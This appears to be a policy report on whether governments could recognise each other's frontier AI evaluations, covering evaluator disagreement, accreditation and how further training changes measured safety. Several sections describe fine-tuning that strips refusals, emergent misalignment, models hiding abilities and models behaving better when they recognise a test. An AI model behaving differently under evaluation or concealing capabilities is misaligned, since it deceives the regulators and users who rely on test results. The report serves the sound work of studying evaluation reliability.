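| 100 | 20 | 34% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.6% | 10–11% |
| 2,500 | 500 | 0.5% | 1% |

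The wording of the limit also matters. If the law allowed a rate of exactly 20 per cent, the chance of two evaluators reaching opposite verdicts would fall to about 38 per cent with 100 trials and 9 per cent with 1,000.

The problem is severe here because the model is close to the limit. If it leaked data in 10 per cent of trials, two laboratories running 100 trials each would disagree less than 1 per cent of the time. But the calculation assumes that the laboratories use the same harness, grader and tasks, and that every trial is independent. Differences in method would usually increase the disagreement.

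### What evaluators could standardise

Many of these differences are avoidable. Evaluators could agree on the tasks, the scoring criteria, the number of trials and how to treat cheating and unfinished runs. They could also report the harness and the state of the safeguards in the same format. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that scoring always be comparable, but lets prompts and settings vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do.

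The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It excludes tests of agents and safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Tests of agents produced some of the largest disagreements in the joint exercises. The AI Security Institute says the network's members will next work on further good practice, particularly for agents.

Secrecy limits how far a second evaluator can check the first. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED), calls for enough information to let others understand and trust a result. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadian advice also supports withholding sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons or methods of bypassing safeguards. A foreign government might particularly want to repeat tests that involve such details.

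A common harness would make results more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Two laboratories that tested Astra in the standard harness might agree on about 63 per cent and both miss what it could do in the adapter. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the agreed emissions test but polluted more on the road.

Differences in language, law and evaluators' skill would remain. Supporters of recognition can fairly reply that other fields, such as medicine inspections, also tolerate some disagreement.

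Evaluators could make a similar allowance for chance. In the example of the two laboratories, each could treat any result from 12 to 28 leaks in 100 trials as too close to call and run more trials. After the first 100 trials, the laboratories would reach opposite verdicts in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. In about nine cases out of ten, both would need to run more trials.

Evaluators can use the number of trials to calculate how much chance affects a result, but not how much a new harness or a more skilled tester would change it. To estimate that, several laboratories would have to test the same model repeatedly, as Singapore and Korea began to do.

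## What would a recognition agreement for frontier model evaluations have to contain?

Governments could plausibly accept each other's test results on frontier models while still deciding for themselves which models are safe enough. Even this limited agreement would need rules on who may test, what access testers get and when a partner may reject a result. Most of these rules have a precedent in AI or in other industries, but no existing agreement combines them.

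Suppose Canada and the UK want to turn their AI partnership into a recognition agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute finds that a new American model completes 40 of 100 simulated computer intrusions. The agreement must specify what Canada accepts by recognizing this result.

### Measurements and judgements

Canada could accept only the measurement, such as 40 successes in 100 attempts by a particular version of the model with particular tools. It could also accept the institute's interpretation, for example that the model would give real help to an unskilled attacker, or even a British judgement that the model is safe enough to release. The interpretation and the judgement depend much more on British circumstances than the measurement does. If Canadian hospitals ran older software than British ones, the same 40 successes would mean more danger in Canada.

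Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief on cooperation between the UK institute and the EU's AI Office. They suggest that the two bodies could recognise each other's evaluation results but should each set risk thresholds to suit their own priorities and risk tolerance. They regard these thresholds as political decisions.

Governments must also decide how to treat the uncertainty in a measurement. If the 100 attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 31 to 50 per cent. Suppose Canada's limit is 45 per cent. The observed rate is below the limit, but the true rate could be above it. Canada might insist that the whole interval be under the limit, while Britain might accept the observed rate. An agreement could require evaluators to report their raw counts and let each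 government apply its own rule.

### Which risks and methods the agreement would cover

The parties would need to agree on a list of risks and a rule for which models to test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in how they define the models covered. Of the 17 that define them, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself together with a numerical trigger.

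The EU presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, while South Korea's threshold is 10^26, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed only the European threshold. An agreement could avoid this problem by listing the evaluations it covers, whatever legal category each country puts the model in. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that cooperation begin with areas such as AI agents, cyber misuse, fraud and biosecurity. Cyber misuse is probably the easiest of these, because several institutes have already run the same hacking puzzles.

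The parties could use the July 2026 guidance from the international network of public institutes as a starting point for common methods, but they would have to write their own rules for testing agents and safeguards. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also want evaluators to distinguish a model's harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and Canada would need both findings.

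### Who may carry out an evaluation

The EU's Code of Practice sets criteria for outside evaluators, but these do not measure how well an evaluator finds capabilities that a model does not readily show. An accreditation body could test this skill by training a model to conceal a known ability and checking whether the evaluator finds it. Thurnherr and colleagues address a related gap by proposing that the UK and the EU develop consistent ways to accredit the people who design evaluations.

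Rules on independence are better developed. Article 31 of the AI Act and the voluntary AEF-1 standard both address conflicts of interest. An agreement would also need a rule on money. It could limit how much of an evaluator's income comes from one developer, and require disclosure of free computing credits and of any right the developer has to edit the report.

Public funding removes some of this pressure, but the British institute still needs developers' consent to test their models. A developer that dislikes a report could refuse access next time.

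### What the existing accreditation standards could offer

Three international standards for assessors could supply part of the text, although their authors did not write any of them for frontier models.

| Standard | Who it is for | What it could contribute | Where it falls short for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Rules on validating methods, estimating uncertainty and keeping records | Evaluators have no reference model with fully known capabilities, and methods change quickly |
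| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | A certification decision by someone who did not carry out the evaluation | A certifier needs a stated requirement, which most frontier risks lack |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit AI management systems | Requirements for auditors who understand AI | The auditor examines the developer's organisation and need not test the model |

ISO/IEC 17025 fits best, because frontier evaluation is mostly testing. Accreditation would cover specified methods, and the laboratory would have to compare its performance with that of other laboratories where possible. A fixed set of hacking puzzles could fit this system fairly easily. Open-ended attempts to bypass a model's safeguards would be harder to accredit, because the result depends on the testers' ingenuity. ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies, may suit that work better because it allows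 inspectors to use professional judgement.

ISO/IEC 17065 would become more useful if a government set pass marks for dangerous capabilities. Until then, a certifier could only confirm that a developer had met its own published commitments.

ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of the three written specifically for AI. According to the website Tesseract Academy, it came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that companies are certified against. Certifiers could therefore issue certificates before there was a dedicated standard for their competence. The site also found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001 in 9,278 records from the register of UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, although the British Standards Institution had announced nine months earlier that UKAS had accredited it for that standard. The search may have missed entries, but an official in Ottawa would need a register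 where such an accreditation is easy to find.

### Access to the model and to the findings

Unlike the Commission, the British institute has no legal right of access to models, and a treaty with Canada would not entitle it to access an American developer's models. Each government would have to require access by law or obtain it by contract.

The agreement could then require a minimum amount of access, such as 20 working days with the exact version the developer plans to release, including a copy with its safeguards switched off. The Canadians would also need a way to confirm that the version on sale is the one the British tested. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend exploring hardware attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence of what is running on it. This could eventually replace the developer's word, but it isn't yet routine in evaluations.

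Sharing findings is a separate problem, because a detailed account of how testers bypassed a safeguard also shows others how to do it. Canada and the UK can share such findings through Five Eyes, but Japan and the EU are not members. Thurnherr and colleagues would keep tests for sensitive national security threats separate, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. They still see value in agreeing on the less sensitive parts of such tests.

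Governments may also worry that a partner will use evaluations to learn commercial secrets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points to suspicions that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency to obtain nuclear technology.

One solution is to divide each report into a public summary, a restricted annex for named officials, and details that never leave the testing country. If a finding depends on those withheld details, Canada could treat it as a warning and investigate further, since it would be unreasonable to require Canada to accept a finding when it isn't allowed to see the evidence.

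### Checks, re-tests and suspension

Singapore and South Korea have already compared their results on the same models, but no agreement requires them to do this regularly. Canada and the UK could commit their institutes to testing one model in common each year, without seeing each other's results until both have finished.

Trager and colleagues also draw on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering. It reviews whether a country has the right laws and whether its system achieves 11 defined outcomes. For an AI institute, an equivalent outcome might be finding the serious vulnerabilities that others later discovered in the same model.

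Canada would also want the right to re-test a model itself. Companies replace and retire models quickly, so this right is of little use unless the developer keeps the tested version available. To discourage routine duplication, the agreement could require Canada to state a reason for re-testing, such as the absence of tests in French, but it should not require Canada to prove the British wrong first.

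An evaluator could be suspended for missing a dangerous capability, failing to disclose a conflict of interest or leaking test material. The procedure in the 1998 EU–US agreement, which can take weeks, would be too slow for a model that a developer can release worldwide in a day. Canada would need to be able to refuse a result immediately and explain afterwards. The agreement should also state which of a suspended evaluator's earlier results remain valid.

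Aviation offers a precedent for a country acting alone within an international system. Trager and colleagues describe how Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, after an airliner from there crashed in Sinai. Other countries could consider Britain's decision when making their own.

### Four proposals for a wider system

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries instead of companies or models. An International AI Organization would check that a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also restrict exports of specialised chips to those countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start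 the regime.

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries mainly to preserve secrecy. A national regulator would deal with its own companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see the most advanced models. Countries could also choose their own ways to meet the standards, and smaller ones could ask the certifying organisation to monitor companies for them. If certification required countries to write the scheme's trade bans into their own law, governments would enforce the bans by default. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stronger version could unravel if a key market left.

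Under this system, Canada would accept British results because the organisation had certified Britain's whole regulatory regime. China similarly recognises foreign pilots' licences if the issuing country's requirements meet international minimum standards. But the proposal assumes that leading AI states will have regulators with licensing or similar powers. Neither the United States nor Britain licenses frontier models today, so the organisation would have little to certify in either country. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the proposal, and the 2026 assessment he co-led with Zeng recommends a more gradual path in which different systems coexist.

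*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that public institutes help write the standards that recognition would depend on. The institutes combine technical expertise with government authority and already work with each other and with domestic companies. The formal process at ISO and IEC is slow, and committees typically revise a standard only every five years.

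The paper rates three possible groups of countries. A group of like-minded states, the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, scores high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. The paper considers this group suited to setting safety thresholds. A group that includes the United States and China might agree on plans for responding to incidents. A global group scores high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. The ratings are the authors' own judgements. The like-minded group also looks less united now that the United States has stayed out of the 2026 Paris call.

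Thurnherr and colleagues propose a more modest approach, in which the UK institute and the AI Office choose one of four levels of cooperation for each task. They can solve a problem together, adapt their separate work so that it fits together, only share information, or act alone. This would let them recognise each other's results for one risk while acting alone on another.

They also suggest that the British institute lead on new methods and the AI Office on building them into regulation. This reflected early 2025, when the institute had evaluated 16 models and the Office none. The Office has since taken part in joint cyber tests, so it is now better able to check British work.

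In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) want to extend the existing accreditation networks, IAF and ILAC, to AI, so that a certifier accredited in one country could gain acceptance in others without the need for a new institution. They argue that outside certification would reassure buyers and give regulators with different rules a shared basis for trust. They would combine a company audit with a product assessment, and have governments favour certified systems when buying AI.

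Mutual recognition would work sooner for a hiring tool than for a frontier model, because accreditation confirms competence in a defined task and frontier evaluators are still defining their task. Google's philanthropic arm funded the report, and large developers would benefit from fewer duplicate assessments. Faveri and colleagues report that OpenAI urged California in 2025 to treat the EU's Code of Practice, or agreements with the federal testing centre, as ways of complying with state rules. California's SB 53 did not go that far.

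### Whether recognition would be worth having

The most obvious benefit of recognition is less duplicated testing. If ten governments each tested the same model for the same cyber capabilities, scarce specialists and the developer's engineers would spend time on similar work. But frontier testing is still mostly voluntary, so recognition would save less work than it does for products that need approval in every market.

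Few countries have enough evaluators of their own. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits in fewer than 40 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed. Recognition would give the others access to better evidence than they could produce alone. But as with Common Criteria, even small countries would need some staff who can spot a poor report, and joint tests could train them.

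Supporters also expect faster access to new models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that common standards would reduce friction between national regimes, and that helping countries meet those standards could widen access if countries with weak oversight would otherwise be cut off. Few governments require their own evaluation before a model is released, and the benefit would grow if more did.

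Opponents fear that developers would choose the most lenient evaluator, and that governments would compete to host it. Developers could exploit chance even if every evaluator were equally strict. Suppose the law requires a model to leak private data in less than 20 per cent of trials, and a model's true rate is 22 per cent. A laboratory that runs 100 independent trials has about a 28 per cent chance of seeing 19 leaks or fewer and wrongly passing the model. If the developer hires three such laboratories, the chance that at least one passes it is:

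1 − 0.722³ ≈ 0.62

A developer could have a model tested by several evaluators and submit only the favourable report. An agreement could prevent this by requiring developers to register each evaluation before it starts and disclose every result. Regular comparisons between evaluators would help expose the lenient ones.

National security is a stronger objection to recognition for some tests than for others. No government is likely to rely entirely on a foreign body to decide whether a model could help attack its power grid. With an exception like the one in the Common Criteria arrangement, Canada could accept British results on fraud but always run its own tests for threats to critical infrastructure.

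The loss of independent checks is harder to remedy. Suppose the British and Canadian institutes each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If both test the model and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4 per cent. If Canada accepts the British result instead of running its own test, the chance of missing it remains 20 per cent.

Supporters can reply that a second test adds little if both institutes use the same tasks and harness, because they will tend to miss the same things. This is a good argument against routine duplication. For the most dangerous capabilities, though, an agreement could require a second evaluation by a team that chooses its own methods, so that the two evaluations are less likely to share blind spots. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly suggest that the UK and the EU interpret some results separately when the methods are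 uncertain. Governments would save less this way, because they would skip the second evaluation only where a mistake would do less harm.

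## How much does further training change what an evaluation measured?

An evaluation tests one version of a model's weights, and even modest further training can make some of its findings wrong. Training on harmless data has made models comply with requests they used to refuse, and narrow training on flawed data has changed how models answer unrelated questions. But other models stayed as safe after fine-tuning or became safer, and sometimes whether a model seemed more or less safe depended on the test or automated judge.

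### Harmless data and weaker refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early result. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer received the worst score.

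| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ slightly within each model because each dataset came with its own standing instructions.

Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a re-test limited to other categories could have missed much of the damage. Training settings that changed the weights more aggressively than Meta recommended generally made Llama-2 less safe.

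Both models are now old, but researchers at Canada's National Research Council found the same pattern in two newer ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets and tested them with 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. After fine-tuning on either dataset, both models complied with substantially more of the requests.

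To find the cause, the researchers kept the questions in the training data but replaced the answers with Llama's own. Training on these did far less damage, and after one pass through Dolly the model was safer than before fine-tuning. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from new content or style in the data, and much less from fine-tuning itself.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied with fewer unsafe requests on average after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Customers fine-tune this model through OpenAI's own service, whose log showed that OpenAI tested each new version against its usage policies before enabling it. Fraser and colleagues suspect that the company also adds safety measures during training or use, but they could not see them. Despite the lower average, when the fine-tuned model did comply, it sometimes produced threats and insults that the original had not.

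### Identical training runs, different results

Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data, for 150 checkpoints in all.

In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes complied with 73 per cent of the unsafe requests after one training run and 82 per cent after another. The difference was about 40 of the 440 requests, although the model's maker would have described both runs in the same way. Some of the gap came from chance in the test, and repeated tests of the same model generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

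An assessor who has tested one model therefore knows less than it seems about the next model trained with the same recipe. If the legal limit were 80 per cent, one of these two Llama models would pass and the other would fail.

### When an automated judge mistakes nonsense for danger

A second study from the National Research Council casts doubt on some of the evidence that fine-tuning makes models less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five datasets, including school mathematics and science questions. For most of the datasets, they compared training settings by how well the model learned its task, as a customer would. They then put 1,840 unsafe requests to the models, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judged the answers.

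Some models became safer. Qwen-3-4B gave harmful answers to 27.0 per cent of the requests before learning to solve mathematics problems and 8.5 per cent afterwards. The same training raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate slightly, from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent.

When the researchers read the answers from models trained on multiple-choice science questions, they found that the models had often lost the ability to hold a conversation and replied to everything with a single letter. Llama Guard, which judged the answers, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although they contained nothing harmful. Training on these questions produced the most alarming results, with harmful answers appearing to rise from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen-3-8B and from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent for the 4B model.

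Even when the answers were coherent, the conclusion could depend on the benchmark. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent. A laboratory in Ottawa using the first benchmark could therefore report an improvement, and one in London using the second could report a decline, with the same model and judge.

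Changing the judge could have a similar effect. SORRY-Bench's own evaluator checks whether the model complied, while Llama Guard checks whether the answer is harmful. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose. Both trends are possible because a model can answer a dangerous question harmlessly, but a regulator who saw only one would misunderstand the change.

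### Fine-tuned models that the public can download

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that others had published online, rather than fine-tuning their own as researchers usually do. They compared eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the official versions on 15 benchmarks. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| What the tests measured | Llama, official | Llama, others' average | Qwen, official | Qwen, others' average |
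|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| Resisting requests for help with cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 46.4 | 26.3 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 |

General ability fell by more than nine points in both families, while safety fell in one and barely moved in the other. The Qwen models also refused many more harmless requests, which a test of harmful requests alone would not reveal.

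The averages for Llama are partly misleading because they include the raw model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions and which is an ancestor of the official version, not a fine-tuned copy. Without the raw model, the average loss in resisting cyber misuse shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.6, and the loss in resisting harmful requests from 4.9 to 3.1. General ability still falls by about 9 points. The averages for both families also include models that someone had deliberately made less safe, so they do not show what ordinary customers should expect.

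Individual models varied widely. One Llama model scored 14 points below the official version on harmful requests, and another scored 6 points above it.

Han and Takahashi also tested four relatives of Llama-3.1-8B and four of Qwen3.5-27B. Average general ability fell from 36.5 to 23.1 for Llama and from 51.4 to 43.0 for Qwen, while resistance to harmful requests rose by 1.4 points in one family and fell by 2.3 in the other. These small safety changes are uncertain, because three AI judges labelled each answer and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of them.

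### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour after training on a narrow task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some claimed, for example, that humans should be enslaved.

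*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the original finding that misaligned answers made up 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the implied reason for writing the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

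The effect differs greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the increase in the rate of bad answers, as a share of the largest increase possible. A model whose rate rose from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.5, because it rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points.

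Ministral-3-14B had the highest average score, 0.565. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. Model size did not explain the differences. Qwen3.8-27B may have been affected so little because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture, so other kinds of training might still affect it. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and the Canadian results on random seeds suggest that repeating the runs would change some of these scores.

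A short re-test can miss the effect. Many researchers use the eight questions from the original study, but training on two of the 13 datasets produced no misaligned answers to them on average. On the fuller test, one of the two raised deception by 0.31 and the other raised discrimination by 0.18. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 across all behaviours but had 0.425 for deception, although that figure is exaggerated because there was little room left for an increase.

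Refusal tests can also miss harmful changes from further training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and found that it gave harmful answers to harmless questions. A standard benchmark of harmful requests showed no strong sign of the change. Domingues and colleagues did find large increases in dangerous answers in some models, so a refusal test may catch the problem, but an assessor can't rely on it.

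Rao and colleagues also give the best reason to doubt that these findings are robust. In their first experiments, training on about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign the model and protect it from later bad training. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but concluded that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data.

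Inspecting the training data may not reveal that it will make a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make a model misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. For now, an assessor still has to test the trained model.

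### Training that preserved safety

Domingues and colleagues also found strong evidence that fine-tuning need not do harm. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained the same models on the same questions with good answers instead of bad ones, and misaligned behaviour barely increased. Qi and colleagues found clear damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, but they used older models and different training settings.

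Adding examples of proper refusals to the training data helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 250 examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. With 1,000 examples, it was 22.1 per cent, still about four times the original model's rate.

Other methods act on the model's weights. SafeLoRA adjusts the result of fine-tuning to keep it closer to the changes made by the developer's alignment training. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, it worked well for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. The rate of harmful answers was 3.2 per cent, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning or in the original model, and accuracy was less than a point below ordinary fine-tuning. But on science questions, Llama-3.2-1B lost at least eight points of accuracy. Qwen-3-8B became both less accurate and less safe than with ordinary fine-tuning.

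*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a more complete success. When internal features linked to misaligned behaviour were suppressed throughout training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero.

Repairing a retrained model can restore one property without restoring another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model that gave no misaligned answers before it was trained on risky financial data. Afterwards, 40.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and its score on an honesty test had fallen from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then steered the model's internal activity towards honesty. One version of the steering raised the honesty score to 79.4 per cent, but 24.2 per cent of answers were still misaligned. A certifier who re-tested only honesty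 would have found an improvement on the original model and missed the misaligned answers.

Han and Takahashi got a similar result with their own safety patch. It raised the Llama models' average resistance to harmful requests by 8.5 points, but three of the eight scored worse overall. A supplier can't promise that such a patch will work on a model it hasn't been tested on.

### When the developer keeps training

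Developers also keep training a model while outsiders evaluate it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack. The earlier one completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily have produced this difference.

Suppose the two checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap of at least three successes in either direction. It counts the ways in which the earlier checkpoint could have had three successes or fewer, divides by all the ways to place nine successes among 20 attempts, and doubles the result because the gap could also have gone the other way:

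P = 2 × Σ C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9), for k = 0 to 3, ≈ 0.37

So equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Researchers usually want this probability below 5 per cent before they claim a difference.

The test doesn't show that the checkpoints were equal either. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, the institute would have needed 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

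A government deciding how to protect its networks may care less about the comparison than about the later checkpoint's result alone. Six successes prove that this checkpoint can finish the simulated attack, whether or not the earlier one was just as good.

Further training can also make the test itself less reliable. In an experimental training run at OpenAI, the measured rate of evaluation awareness (signs that a model recognises it is being tested) rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with real users, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less pollution in emissions tests than on the road.

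Suppose a model leaks private data in 10 per cent of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of test conversations before further training and 20.6 per cent afterwards, the measured leak rate falls from 9.8 to 7.9 per cent. With a legal limit of 9 per cent, the model would fail before the training and pass afterwards, although it would still leak data in 10 per cent of real conversations.

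This example assumes the worst case, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as usual. One experimental run is also weak evidence of how often training has this effect. But evaluators who compare two checkpoints should measure test awareness in both, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model behaves better or has only become better at recognising tests.

### Which findings survive which changes

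The table is a rough guide to what an accepting government could still rely on. It does not show whether the law requires a new assessment.

| What the evaluation measured | After fine-tuning on harmless data | After training on narrow, flawed data | After more training by the developer | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Often higher in the subject taught; general ability may fall | Changed little in most models tested | May rise, fall or stay the same | Fairly sure for small open models; unsure for dangerous capabilities |
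| Refusals | May weaken, hold or improve | Strongly weakened in some models and hardly at all in others | Depends on what the developer trains for | Sure that they can change; unsure in which direction |
| Tendencies, such as deception | Changed little in the best-controlled experiment | Can change broadly, even on unrelated subjects | Little public evidence; more evaluation awareness could hide a change | Fairly sure that the effect exists; unsure how large it is |
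| Safeguards outside the model | Stay in place if the provider keeps them | Stay in place if the provider keeps them | Stay in place if the developer keeps them | Sure that training leaves them unchanged; unsure that they work as well |

Further training is more likely to overturn a finding that a model can't do something dangerous than a finding that it can. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 46 to 68 per cent, though part of this gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. Training in biology or hacking could similarly give a model a skill it lacked when the evaluators tested it. None of these fine-tuning experiments directly measured whether this happens. Even the cyber tests in Han and Takahashi's comparison mostly measured whether a model would help with an attack, not how good its help would be.

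Retraining a model does not change its filters or other external safeguards, but the model may start to produce text that they handle badly. Llama Guard, which Meta designed to screen conversations, wrongly flagged one-letter answers from the retrained Qwen models as unsafe. A filter could also miss harmful answers in an unfamiliar style. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters.

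These findings are less certain for frontier models. Most of the fine-tuning experiments used open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters and cheap training methods, because researchers could afford to repeat them and inspect the results. For models that only their developers can train, the evidence available to outsiders is mostly isolated results, such as those from the 20 attempts with Mythos Preview and the single OpenAI run.

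## When does the law treat a retrained model or system as a new one?

In the EU, a high-risk AI system becomes a new one when an unplanned change affects its compliance with the AI Act or alters its intended purpose, with or without retraining. A general-purpose model remains the same model however much its developer retrains it. Another firm that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses far more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. American state laws largely let developers decide which changes count.

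### The test for high-risk systems

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight, or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

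Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment because, according to Recital 128, it is legally a new system. Systems that keep learning in use are exempt for changes that the provider set out in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation.

Under the definition, compliance must be "affected" but need not get worse, so a literal reading could cover retraining that makes a system more accurate. Recital 128 is broader still, because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance.

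The test comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, sets out the guide's three criteria for treating a modified product as new:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased
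- someone makes the modified product available or, where the law covers this, puts it into service

Replacing a worn factory motor with an identical one is only a repair, but fitting one twice as powerful may expose workers to a hazard that nobody assessed. The AI Act keeps the Blue Guide's exception for foreseen changes, but a system given a new purpose counts as new even if it is no more dangerous than before.

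Under Article 25, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk, and must arrange the new assessment. The original provider must supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access.

Systems sold before the rules apply have no initial conformity assessment, and most need one only after a significant change in design, which recital 177 equates in substance with a substantial modification. Because no change to such a system could have been "planned in the initial conformity assessment", its provider may find it harder to argue that retraining was routine.

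### A recruitment tool, changed in five ways

CERRE applies the test to a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor had the tool assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos.

CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it, but does not decide whether four milder variants are. The last column of the table shows how the Act's definition applies to all five.

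| Change | New purpose? | Could it affect compliance? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for promotions, with new data and video analysis | Yes | Yes | Substantial |
| The retailer uses it to recruit for all its jobs | Perhaps | Yes, if it is less accurate for other jobs | Unclear, but risky for the retailer |
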